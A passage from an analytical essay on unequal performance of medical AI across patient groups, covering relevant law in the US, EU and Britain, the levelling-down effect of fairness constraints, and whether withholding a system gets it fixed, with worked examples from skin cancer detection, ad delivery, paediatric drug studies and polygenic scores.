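Berkeley told investigators in May 2015, more than a year before their findings, that it would soon limit new recordings to enrolled students for budget reasons. This complicates the account people often give, that disability law destroyed a free resource, because the findings can help explain why the public lost the archive but not why Berkeley stopped adding to it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint Pursuant to the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2022) describes a new review in 2021, which found that more than 20,000 of the videos still on Berkeley's public YouTube channels had no captions or only automatic ones. In November 2022 the department sued and settled on the same day. Berkeley denied breaking the law but agreed to a court order, the department's *Consent Decree Pursuant to the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2022), which ran to June 2026. Berkeley had to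 make its new recordings accessible within nine months. It had three years to fix older YouTube videos that had at least 750 views or were less than two years old, and anyone could ask it to fix the others.

The order also requires that when someone reports a barrier, Berkeley try in good faith to fix the recording rather than remove it from public access. Without a clause like this, an institution can satisfy a duty to treat two groups alike by offering nothing to either. A regulator could write a similar clause for AI, requiring developers who learn of a performance gap to try to close it before withdrawing the system, unless the system is doing harm. But Berkeley's clause covers only material that the university makes public, so it didn't restore public access to the lectures behind the login.

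### What must hospitals and developers do about a performance gap?

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include both AI and paper flowcharts for deciding whom to treat first. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024), the duties on such tools began on 1 May 2025 and bind any provider that takes payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. The rule therefore usually covers private hospitals, but not software companies that take no federal health money.

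The rule doesn't forbid hospitals from using a tool that works unequally. It requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A skin cancer detector that takes in only a photograph may not count as using race as an input, so a hospital might have no specific duty to investigate it, though the general ban on discrimination still applies.

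The rule's duties on decision tools have survived so far. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity, and LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that in June 2026 the health department announced it wouldn't enforce those parts. Enforcement of the remaining duties may be weak, however, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that unintentionally harm a group, and most performance gaps are unintended.

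The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts more of the burden on developers. It treats AI in most medical devices as high-risk, so developers must use data that are sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, check the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take appropriate steps against them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also tell users how well the system works for particular groups. A hospital could then see whether it was buying the detector of Case 1 or of Case 3. The Act sets no maximum gap in performance between groups. As of December 2026, its duties for AI in medical devices don't yet apply. They were due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

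In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers public and private providers of services. It forbids indirect discrimination, which means applying the same practice to everyone when it puts people of one race or sex, for example, at a particular disadvantage. Providers have a defence if the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Releasing the detector in Case 1 might put B at a particular disadvantage, because the Act compares B with A, not with B's own baseline. But the hospital would have a strong defence, since release finds more cancers in both groups.

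British public bodies must also consider equality when they make decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it used live facial recognition, because it had never taken reasonable steps to check the software for bias by race or sex. The court didn't find that the software was biased. A public hospital that bought the detector without asking for results by skin colour could also breach the duty, even if the detector turned out to work equally well for everyone.

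### Would it be lawful to offer the detector only to group A?

Selective deployment can be safer for patients than full release, but it is legally riskier in some ways. Under the Equality Act, treating someone less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, even if the aim is good. The Act's definition of race includes colour, so a hospital couldn't avoid the problem by sorting patients by skin tone.

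In Case 3, a hospital could argue that it isn't treating patients in B less favourably, since clinicians find more of their cancers than the AI does. That may not be enough. In 1989, the House of Lords ruled that Birmingham's council had discriminated against girls by providing fewer grammar school places for them than for boys, which denied them a choice that many people reasonably valued. Nobody had to prove that grammar schools were better. The hospital might also argue that patients the detector works for and patients it doesn't work for aren't in comparable situations. This is a better argument, but it is weak in Case 1, where the detector would help both groups.

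Sorting by sex is easier to defend than sorting by race. The Act allows some services for one sex only, for instance when only that sex needs them. Huq notes that the US Constitution leaves government some room to treat women and men differently, but subjects almost any use of racial categories to the strictest test. Section 1557 covers race and colour, so a federally funded hospital would take a serious legal risk if it had an explicit rule barring Black patients from an AI system.

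The hospital would do better to sort images than people, sending any photograph on which the detector is unreliable to a clinician, whoever the patient is. More of B's photographs would go to clinicians than A's, but in Great Britain the hospital could defend the rule by showing that it finds more cancers. This works only if the hospital can tell when the detector is unreliable, and a detector trained on few dark-skinned patients may give wrong answers with high confidence.

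In Great Britain, withholding the detector from everyone wouldn't remove a hospital's legal risk, because the clinicians' own ten-point gap would remain. A cautious hospital lawyer might still prefer to withhold it, since nobody could then complain that another group got it.

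## What does it cost to make a system work equally well for everyone?

A detector that worked equally well for both groups would spare the hospital most of these legal worries. But a developer can equalise performance by making the detector better for group B or worse for group A, and engineers who set their software to equalise error rates often end up with a detector that is worse for group A.

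### How a fairness rule makes a system worse

Machine learning software trains a system by repeatedly adjusting it to improve a score, such as the share of patients it classifies correctly. To reduce a performance gap, developers often add a condition. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) gives the example of a limit on the difference in accuracy between groups. The software then looks for the best-scoring system that meets the condition.

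Suppose the detector in Case 1 already does as well as its data allow. It finds 85% of the cancers in A and 60% in B, and the developer now requires equal detection rates with no extra false alarms. The software can't raise B's rate because its data don't help it tell more of B's cancers from harmless moles. It can lower A's rate without new information, by missing cancers it now finds. It therefore ends up at 60% for both groups, losing 225 detections a year in A and gaining none in B. The table shows what the same rule does in each case.

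| | Found in A | Found in B | Total | Compared with full release | Compared with withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, both at 60% | 540 | 60 | 600 | −225 | +10 |
| Case 2, both at 50% | 450 | 50 | 500 | −315 | −90 |
| Case 3, both at 40% | 360 | 40 | 400 | −405 | −190 |

In Case 1 the equalised detector finds exactly as many of A's cancers as the clinicians do, so it loses nearly all of its benefit. In Cases 2 and 3 a hospital would do better to withhold the detector than to use the equalised version.

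A developer can close the gap between groups simply by making a system less accurate. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that a developer could replace some of a system's predictions with coin tosses. The gap would shrink as the share of coin tosses grew, and if every prediction were a coin toss, the system would perform equally for all groups but be useless.

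In practice, B's rate can usually be improved at least a little, and a fairness rule may give B a small gain while causing A a larger loss. But sometimes a rule makes A worse off without helping B. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) studied why this levelling down occurs and how common it is, including in the software toolkits that developers use to make systems fairer. They found that many current fairness measures work by making every group worse off, or by lowering performance for the better-served groups. They cite a 2022 computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which existing fairness methods narrowed gaps by degrading performance for all groups, most of all for the best-served.

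Mittelstadt and colleagues blame the habit of defining fairness as a smaller gap, which commits engineers to a strict egalitarianism that few of them would defend. An engineer who equalises the detector in Case 1 loses nine cancer detections for each point the gap narrows, probably without knowing it. That is the same loss per point as withholding the detector in Case 2.

Newer medical experiments have mixed results. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six approaches to bias across 15 chest conditions. The approaches didn't differ significantly in how widely performance varied between groups, but they did differ in how well they performed for the worst-served group. The untreated system was among the best on that measure, and the worst was a version that used a neural network to disguise signs of patients' age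 and sex in the images.

### How good can the trade-off get?

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) derives a general limit on what such methods can achieve. It considers yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whom to treat, based on a prediction of how likely each person is to have a disease. The Pareto frontier is the set of decision rules that can't be made fairer without losing performance, or better-performing without losing fairness. Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on this frontier consists of a risk cut-off for each group. Under any other kind of rule, the decision-maker could improve performance by changing the decisions for two sets of people in a group at once, while keeping the group's average benefit the same.

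The limit applies whether engineers alter the data, the training or the finished system's outputs. Getting past it takes new information about each patient, such as a second kind of image. More photographs of the existing kind bring a system closer to the frontier by helping it learn what such photographs can reveal. More data can therefore help with dark skin but not with the stool test for bowel cancer.

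A system that falls short of the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness can become fairer without making anyone worse off. Wilms and Heitz tested an earlier fairness method on predicting from US census data who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their own cut-offs were more accurate than the earlier method's at the same level of fairness. The earlier method had no access to the protected attribute, but it still applied different cut-offs to the two groups because other details about a person revealed their group.

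A rule on the frontier can still be appalling. Wilms and Heitz invented a population in which treatment helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't, and looked for the best rules that brought two groups' average benefit closer together. Beyond a certain point, the best rule treated the members of one group who were least likely to have the disease and refused those most likely to have it. This rule levels down by deliberately treating the wrong people. Doctors would reject it if it were written down, but an opaque system could do much the same without anyone noticing.

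### What happened when Meta evened out its adverts

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a U.S. Department of Justice case accusing it of discrimination in showing housing adverts. Advertisers choose a target audience, but Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the advert, partly by predicting who will click. Under the settlement, Meta must keep the racial and sex mix of the people who see a housing advert close to that of the advert's target audience. It does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular viewers.

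Imana, Shen and colleagues bought the same adverts with and without this system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They used six adverts, including one for a hair product and one for golf, and switched the system on by labelling them as housing adverts. Each advert ran for a day on a $20 budget, to audiences of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. Of the 36 pairs, half tested race and half tested sex.

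The system worked by the settlement's measure, which is the share of an advert's views that would have to go to people of another race to match the target mix. In all 18 pairs that tested race, that share was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. But the adverts also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Imana and colleagues found that in four of the six pairs for the hair product advert, both groups saw it less.

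The evidence for levelling down within groups comes from one advert with a small budget. The two versions also ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference. The drop in reach across all 36 pairs is stronger evidence that the fairness system reduced the total being shared out.

Imana and colleagues also split the $20 equally between separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. The settlement allowed Meta's worse method because its terms covered only the mix of views. An advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Imana and colleagues suggest also requiring that the total number of views not fall. A regulator who wanted smaller gaps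 in medical AI could similarly require that no group's results get worse.

### How an equal-accuracy rule can harm the people it is for

A rule that equalises accuracy can also change how doctors use a system. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that sells a diagnostic AI and a doctor who chooses between two treatments, consulting the AI when she is unsure. The firm earns a fee for each use and must spend more to improve accuracy for a disadvantaged group (B) than for an advantaged group (A). Each use burdens the patient, for example with a charge or discomfort, and earns the doctor a payment.

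If a regulator requires equal accuracy, the firm complies mostly by cutting accuracy for group A, because raising it for group B is expensive. Accuracy for group B rises a little, so the doctor consults the AI about more patients in that group. For some of them, the improvement in treatment is too small to justify the cost, but she uses the AI anyway because she is paid for using it.

Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 to a patient, and doctors face no legal liability for using a tool that works unequally. The model's equations then imply that the average gain per patient, compared with never using the AI, is

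$$(a - c)^2 - r^2$$

Here $a$ is the AI's accuracy minus the 50% expected from a coin toss, $c$ is the cost to the patient, and $r$ is the weight the doctor gives to her payment. The formula applies only when $a$ is greater than $c - r$, because otherwise the doctor never uses the AI. The table uses invented figures, with $c$ at 0.10, $r$ at 0.08, groups of equal size, and accuracy three times as costly to improve for B. The right treatment counts as 100 points.

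| | AI's accuracy | Patients for whom the doctor uses it | Average gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the rule | 72% | 40% | +0.80 |
| B, before the rule | 57% | 11% | −0.57 |
| Both, after the rule | 61% | 18% | −0.63 |

Both groups lose. In B, each use of the AI does less harm than before, but doctors use it for 18% of patients instead of 11%. B was already worse off with the AI than without it. The formula shows that, where there is no liability, the rule can harm B only if the AI was already harming B on average. This is a form of Case 3 in the skin cancer example, caused by a doctor's incentives as well as a detector's errors.

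The result is therefore a better argument against paying doctors for each use than against equal accuracy. Luan and colleagues note that if the doctor loses something by using the AI, such as reputation, the rule can't make disadvantaged patients worse off. B also gains if the firm's fee is high enough to make it invest heavily in B's accuracy. They also find that a small risk of being sued makes doctors consult the AI less often for disadvantaged patients, while a larger risk can push the firm to improve the AI for them. These findings come from a model, and nobody has yet measured how strong the effects are in real clinics.

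### Ways of raising the worse-served group

The most obvious remedy is more data, which requires money and time but need not take anything from A. Some developers try to save time by generating artificial images. *FairGen* (2026) added such images to the training data for skin, brain and chest diagnosis. In one comparison, this modestly raised a lagging male group's score, from 0.71 to 0.74, without lowering the better-served group's. The score is the chance that the system ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. However, the software that generates the images still needs real ones to learn from.

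A system can work badly for a group because its labels are wrong, even when data are plentiful. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that warns intensive care staff in Bern of circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead. The system defined failure partly as blood pressure below a fixed level. This definition suited neurological patients badly, because doctors often use drugs to keep their blood pressure high, and the system caught only 48% of their circulatory failures. When the researchers raised the pressure limit for this group by 10 units, the figure rose to 63%, though respiratory patients did slightly worse. The two percentages may not be fully comparable, because the change redefined what counts as a failure. But the usual remedies, adjusting the scores for each group and training separate models, had not helped neurological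 patients at all. Jones and Glocker argue more generally that different causes of bias may need different remedies.

Separate models help when groups differ in ways that a single model handles badly. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) trains one for each group, so improving B's model doesn't change A's. But each model learns mainly from its own group's patients, which is a serious drawback when B has few of them. Adapting the shared model to B reduces this problem. Someone also has to maintain and test several systems instead of one.

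Developers can also lower the cut-off at which the system flags patients in B. This takes almost no time but causes more false alarms, so we now drop the example's assumption that the number of false alarms never changes. Suppose the hospital examines 10,000 people in B each year, of whom 100 have cancer, and the detector in Case 1 wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. If the risk scores of sick and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the cut-off has these effects.

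| Cancers found in B | False alarms in B | Extra false alarms per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 990 | |
| 70 | 1,550 | 56 |
| 80 | 2,420 | 87 |
| 85 | 3,060 | 128 |

Raising B's detection rate to match A's 85% would triple the false alarms, and the last few cancers found would each add the most. If doctors thought that finding one cancer justified up to 99 false alarms, they would stop at a detection rate of about 78%. Going further would harm patients in B on balance, because they would have the unnecessary biopsies. A developer who matches detection rates only by changing the cut-off can therefore make B worse off, even though the system finds more of B's cancers.

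Another approach trains the system to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst. Making the system worse for A is never a goal in itself, since that doesn't help B. But this approach can lead to a large loss in A for a tiny gain in B. If B's rate rose from 60% to 62% while A's fell from 85% to 75%, the hospital would find two more cancers in B and 90 fewer in A. A prioritarian would accept that only if one detection in B mattered more than 45 in A.

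Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. The developer sets a level that the system must reach for every group, such as finding 70% of cancers, without lowering the rate for any group already above it. This turns the sufficiency view into a rule that software can apply. In the table, raising B to 70% produces 560 extra false alarms, far fewer than parity does. Minimum rates still lower accuracy when a system can reach them only by flagging more healthy people, so a sensible rule would limit false alarms too. If the detector then couldn't reach 70% in B, the developer would know that adjusting the software further wouldn't help and that it needed better data or a better test.

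### Small groups and rare diseases

Each further improvement usually takes more data than the one before. If B's shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of photographs, as random errors usually do, halving it takes four times as many, and cutting it from 25 points to five takes 25 times as many. A detector trained on 500 cancers from B would then need 12,500. The hospital in the example sees 100 of B's cancers a year, so collecting the rest in two years would take about 60 hospitals like it. Cutting the shortfall from five points to one would take more than 300,000 cancers, and a rare disease may not have that many cases.

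It is also hard to measure how much worse a system works for a small group. If a detector finds 60 of 100 cancers, its true rate probably lies between 50% and 69%. If it finds six of ten, the range is roughly 31% to 83%, which is too wide to say with confidence whether it works better or worse than a clinician. Splitting patients by skin tone, sex and age at once soon produces groups of this size. One large study avoided the problem by adjusting two risk scores only for groups of at least 5,000 people, using data on more than a million patients for each score.

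Hoche and colleagues argue that correcting a system's bias may do more harm than good overall if it lowers accuracy for everyone else and the system will be used on very few patients from the group it serves badly. This is reasonable when there is such a trade-off. But giving those few patients a clinician's second opinion doesn't lower accuracy for anyone else, so the argument doesn't justify the hospital leaving them with the detector alone.

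### Does the improvement hold up in another hospital?

A remedy that narrows a gap in one hospital's records may fail elsewhere, where patients, equipment and diagnostic habits differ. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of ways to reduce bias, published between 2018 and 2024. Four tested their method on data from an independent source, and a fifth did so in part. None of the 16 had evidence from use in actual care. Some had even weaker designs. One reduced the number of men in its data to balance the sexes but never compared the result with a system trained on the original data, so it couldn't show whether balancing had helped.

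Nobody can therefore say with confidence how often these remedies last. The studies Tseng and colleagues reviewed include encouraging cases, such as a Covid-19 screening system tested in hospitals in richer and poorer countries, and a system for judging surgeons' skills that was trained in one hospital and tested in two others. But a developer who promises that a gap will close after two years of work is usually relying on results from a single source of data. A hospital would be wise to check the improved system on its own patients before relying on the new figures.

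### When is closing a gap too costly?

Some gaps may not be worth closing. The intensive care system missed about 23 more circulatory failures per 1,000 men than per 1,000 women, and Hoche and colleagues thought this could be ethically acceptable because the difference was small. But those 23 failures are well worth preventing if doing so takes little money or delay. A better test is what else the same money or delay could achieve for the same group.

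Suppose the two-year data project costs £2 million, and the hospital then uses the improved detector for five years. If the detector finds 20 more cancers a year in B than the one in Case 1, it finds 100 more in all, at £20,000 each. The hospital could instead pay clinicians £400,000 a year to examine everyone in B alongside the AI. If they found ten more cancers a year, each would cost £40,000. Spending the money on photographs helps B more, so the project isn't too costly.

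If B were a tenth of the size, the photographs would still cost about £2 million, because the software would need just as many. But they would lead to only ten extra detections in five years, at £200,000 each. The clinicians would have a tenth as many people to examine, so their cost per cancer would still be £40,000. B would then gain more if the hospital paid for the clinicians and spent the rest of the £2 million on something else B's members need, such as faster treatment. If ten hospitals of this kind shared the photographs, the cost per cancer would fall back to £20,000, and the photographs would again be the better choice. So a developer who calls a project too costly should first show that it has looked for others to share the cost.

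Withholding the detector in Case 1 for two years while the data come in would mean 20 fewer detections for B than using it in the meantime. The delay therefore helps B only if the work wouldn't otherwise get done.

The comparison has to stay within group B because almost any spending on a small group looks wasteful next to spending on a group nine times its size. It also assumes that someone will spend the money on the alternative, but a company that saves £2 million by not collecting photographs will normally keep it, leaving B with neither the photographs nor the clinicians. A regulator could accept the company's claim that the project is too costly on condition that the company pays for the alternative. And if the gap exists because the company ignored dark skin when it first gathered its data, some of the cost results from its own neglect, and B shouldn't have to bear it.

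## Does holding a system back get it fixed sooner?

Keeping the detector from everyone for two years helps group B only if the developer would otherwise leave the gap open, and the developer might. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* points out that closing it is costly, and B makes up only a tenth of the patients. Once a hospital has bought a detector that works well for the other nine-tenths, it may not pay much more for a better one. A developer who can't sell the detector until the gap closes has a much stronger reason to close it.

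The leverage argument for withholding is that holding a system back gets it fixed sooner. If that happens, patients in B end up with a better detector than they would otherwise have had, so withholding isn't levelling down. Whether it happens depends on how developers respond when a regulator or a large customer refuses their system.

### Ten years of the detector

The table starts from Case 1 and shows how many cancers doctors would find over ten years. The improved detector is the one that needs two more years of data.

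| | Found in A | Found in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, and the developer never fixes the gap | 7,650 | 600 | 8,250 |
| Withhold for two years, then release the improved detector | 7,200 | 740 | 7,940 |
| Release, and the developer fixes the gap in two years | 7,650 | 760 | 8,410 |
| Withhold, and the developer gives up | 5,400 | 500 | 5,900 |

If the developer would never fix the gap after release, withholding the detector for two years gives B 140 more detections and A 450 fewer. Withholding is then the better choice if one detection in B counts for more than about 3.2 in A. That is far below the 22.5 needed in Case 3, and health economists who give a lot of extra weight to the less healthy could accept it. But if the developer fixes the gap on time after release, both A and B do better than under withholding. Anyone who can hold the developer to a promise to do so should therefore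 release the detector at once.

In Case 1, B loses 30 detections for each year without the fix if clinicians work alone, and 20 if the hospital uses the current AI. Withholding the AI therefore leaves B better off only if it shortens the wait by more than a third. If the developer would have finished in three years anyway, B gains nothing from a fix in two, and A still loses 450 detections. In Case 2, any shortening of the wait helps B. In Case 3, B is better off without the detector until the developer fixes it, even if withholding it doesn't speed up the fix.

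The result also depends on how long the hospital keeps using the detector. If a better product replaces it after three years, B gains nothing from withholding it. If that happens after five years, B gains 40 detections, but each would have to count for more than 11 detections in A for withholding to be the better choice.

### Do companies finish the job after approval?

The United States has imposed a duty of this kind on drug companies since 2003. Companies test most new drugs on adults, so doctors often give them to children without good evidence about whether they work or what dose to give. Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, can let a company sell a drug for adults while requiring the company to study it in children by a set date.

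*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2023 with a requirement that companies study them in children. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies finished 24.3% by the original deadline and 55% in all. More than half of the studies received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, companies should have finished 92% of the studies, but they had finished 59.5%.

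Unfavorable results took longest to reach doctors. On average, a drug's label changed 5.7 years after its first approval when the studies led to approval for children, and 8.3 years after when they failed to show that the drug was safe and effective in children. Only seven drugs were in the second group, but their delays matter most because doctors could prescribe the drugs to children in the meantime.

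Trials in children are hard to run, and many of these delays may have had nothing to do with weak incentives. But McGonigle and colleagues also suggest that families may be reluctant to join a randomised trial when they can already get the drug outside it. So releasing a product can make the missing evidence harder to collect. This is less of a worry for the detector, because a patient can use it and still give the developer a photograph. But a first release could still entrench the gap if hospitals reorganise their clinics around the detector and won't switch to a rival that works better for B.

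Suppose the developer took as long to fix the detector as companies took to finish these studies, about a quarter of which were done within five years and 59.5% within ten. Group B would then get roughly 655 detections over ten years, 85 fewer than if the detector were withheld for two years. Withholding would be the better choice if one detection in B counted for more than about 5.3 in A. This comparison favours withholding, because it assumes that a developer under pressure would finish in exactly two years, while companies planned to take 5.6 years on average over the paediatric studies.

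The FDA did little to enforce the duty. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, found that 65 of 137 studies had fallen behind. The FDA sent noncompliance letters about nine of them. Companies later finished two, and the other seven were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter. The law allowed the FDA to go to court to stop sales of a drug, but not to fine the company or withdraw the drug's approval over a missing study.

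Congress changed part of this in February 2026. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026) explains that companies can now face fines and other criminal or civil penalties if they haven't shown due diligence, but the FDA still can't withdraw approval. The House's version of the change, the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*, applies the penalties only to failures at least 180 days after enactment, so from August 2026. It is too early to know whether they work. Karst also describes how a company could avoid the duty by getting approval for a generic copy of its own drug, which the duty doesn't cover, and then giving up the original approval. He knows of no company that has done this.

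Companies seem to do better when they can lose the approval. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some cancer drugs early, because of signs that they will probably help patients, provided the company runs a further trial. According to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025), 61% of the 167 uses approved this way by 2022 had full approval by August 2024, 19% had lost their approval and 20% were still waiting. Full approval took a median of 3.1 years. Adults with cancer may be easier to recruit than children, and some of these companies had three decades to finish, so the difference isn't all due to the threat of losing approval. Still, the comparison supports the idea that leverage works, and it shows that a regulator can have leverage after release, because patients could use these drugs while the trials went on.

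Starting the extra work earlier also seems to help. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* (2024) notes that companies resolve these early approvals faster when they start the further trial before approval. A regulator could hold back the detector until the developer has signed up hospitals to collect photographs from B, which might take a few months rather than two years.

Companies have a poor record of studying medical devices after approval. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) reports that, within eight to ten years, companies had completed and published about a third of the studies that the FDA ordered after approval. An expert quoted in the review called the incentive to run proper trials at that stage "so low". The review excluded AI software, and there is little direct evidence on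 whether AI developers close performance gaps between groups after release.

For many AI devices, outsiders couldn't tell whether a gap had closed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023 and found that many of their public summaries lacked information on patients' demographics or on bias. The FDA has, however, made fixes easier to deliver. Under 2024 guidance, described in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026), manufacturers can specify planned updates in advance and then make them without a new application. A developer could put the improvement for B into such a plan, with a date, but the guidance was written to permit updates, so the regulator would need another way to require them.

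### Does using a system supply the missing data?

Releasing the detector might itself speed up the fix, since every patient it examines adds a photograph. But doctors usually take a biopsy only when something looks suspicious. The hospital would soon learn which flagged moles were cancers, but it might not learn for years about the cancers the AI missed, which are the cases the developer needs most. A clinician who examined B's patients alongside the AI would find some of those cancers, which would improve both the patients' diagnoses and the developer's data.

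A hospital that withholds an AI system can still gather data from its patients. *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* (2026) reports that, in studies of the genetics of heart disease published since 2024, more than half of the participants each year came from datasets linked to health records. Hospitals collected these records through ordinary care and didn't have to release a genetic test to do so. The median number of ancestry groups in a study nearly tripled in four years.

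### The case of polygenic risk scores

A polygenic risk score estimates a person's inherited risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the genomes of large numbers of people. A variant that looks important is often just a marker, usually inherited with the variant that affects risk, and which variants are inherited together differs between populations. A score is therefore less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied.

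Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*, tested polygenic scores derived from European data on 17 traits, such as height and blood measurements. Accuracy was 1.6 times lower in Hispanic and Latino Americans than in Europeans, 2.5 times lower in East Asians and 4.9 times lower in Africans. About 79% of the participants in the underlying studies were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. Despite these gaps, they wrote that the scores' benefits "inevitably will and should be pursued", and urged researchers to give priority to more diverse data.

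Ambry Genetics and Myriad Genetics both sold polygenic scores for breast cancer only for people of European ancestry. *Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report* (2021) reports that Ambry then stopped offering its score, while Myriad launched one validated for women of all ancestries. Myriad is a counterexample to the claim that developers stop once they have sold to the majority, though two companies are too few to settle the question.

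The data have improved slowly. Most participants in All of Us, a US government research programme, come from communities that earlier genetic research neglected. Yet *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (2026) reports that 90.53% of study participants had European ancestry in mid-2025, and describes minimal progress for people of African ancestry over the past decade. That figure may have been counted differently from the earlier 79%, so the two don't show that the imbalance got worse.

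Polygenic scores trained on European data still lose about 80% of their relative performance in people of African ancestry, according to *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (2026). In *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* (2026), newer scores for an irregular heartbeat outperformed an earlier score in every ancestry group in All of Us. But the test included 11,087 European patients with the condition and only 90 South Asian ones, so the South Asian result is uncertain.

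Researchers can also adapt a European score using data from a few thousand people from another population. In *PRANA*, Levi, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for South Asian, East Asian and Ashkenazi Jewish people, and mostly improved the scores' performance by 5% to 20%. If a score is 40% as accurate in East Asians as in Europeans, a 20% improvement raises that to 48%. The team didn't test the method on people of African ancestry, for whom the gap is widest.

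Keeping the scores out of clinics in 2019 would probably not have closed the gap much faster, because most of the missing data has to come from large research studies, and the people who run and fund those studies don't depend on selling scores. Withholding a system puts pressure on its developer, which does little good when someone else has to fix the problem.

Withholding the scores could also have hurt the people it was meant to protect. *Contextualizing the Utility of Polygenic Risk Scores using Absolute Risk Models* (Fu, Kachuri and colleagues, 2026) estimated how useful scores would be for telling apart people at high and low risk of prostate cancer. The estimated usefulness was twice as high for African Americans as for European Americans, and seven times as high for the risk of dying of the disease, even though the scores are least accurate for African Americans. As with the diabetes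 model, a group with a higher underlying risk can gain more from a less accurate tool. These are projections for one cancer, and they don't show that patients who get a score live longer.

### What if the developer walks away?

Refusing the detector may end the project. Sales of the first version might have paid for the photographs, and a developer who expects to spend £2 million on a small group may decide to build something else. Karst similarly argues that the duty to study drugs in children can make a profitable drug effectively worthless. If the developer gives up, B gets 500 detections over ten years, 100 fewer than if the hospital had released the unfixed detector.

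Withholding therefore helps B on average only if the developer has more than about a 42% chance of finishing the work in two years. At 50%, B gains 20 detections over the ten years, while A loses 1,350. The chance depends partly on who refuses the system. A single hospital has little influence over a developer with 200 other customers, but its patients lose all the benefit of the system while it waits. A national health service or a regulator has much more influence.

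Even when refusal gets the detector fixed, the improved version comes too late for the 20 people in B who miss a diagnosis because of the delay. But if the hospital releases the detector and the developer never fixes it, 160 people in B miss out on a diagnosis over the following eight years. Those people are easier to ignore because nobody can name them yet.

A regulator can put financial pressure on the developer without harming patients. In Case 1, the threat to withdraw a released detector isn't very credible, because the developer knows that withdrawal would harm both groups. Suppose instead that the developer has to deposit £3 million before release, and gets it back only when an independent test shows that the detector finds 80% of B's cancers. Finishing the £2 million project is then cheaper than abandoning it. If a small company doesn't have £3 million, hospitals could hold back part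 of the price each year instead. And if the gap turned out to come from anatomy, so that no number of photographs would close it, the regulator could spend the deposit on clinicians to examine patients in B.

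## Should a system be withheld only from the people it serves badly?

In Case 3, where the detector would harm group B, a hospital may not need to refuse the detector for everyone. It could use it for group A and keep relying on clinicians for group B. Vandersluis and Savulescu made the main case for this policy, called selective deployment, in 2024. They argue from two examples, a breast cancer tool that its makers don't offer to men and an imagined version of Google's DermAssist that fails on dark skin.

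### A breast cancer tool for women only

Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a tool that predicts how a woman with breast cancer is likely to fare under different treatments. They used the health records of nearly a million women and no men. Only one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women who do, about 3,000 men a year in the United States, but these men are 35% more likely than women to die of it. Men have different hormones and the disease presents differently in them, so a prediction based on women's records could lead to the wrong treatment for a man.

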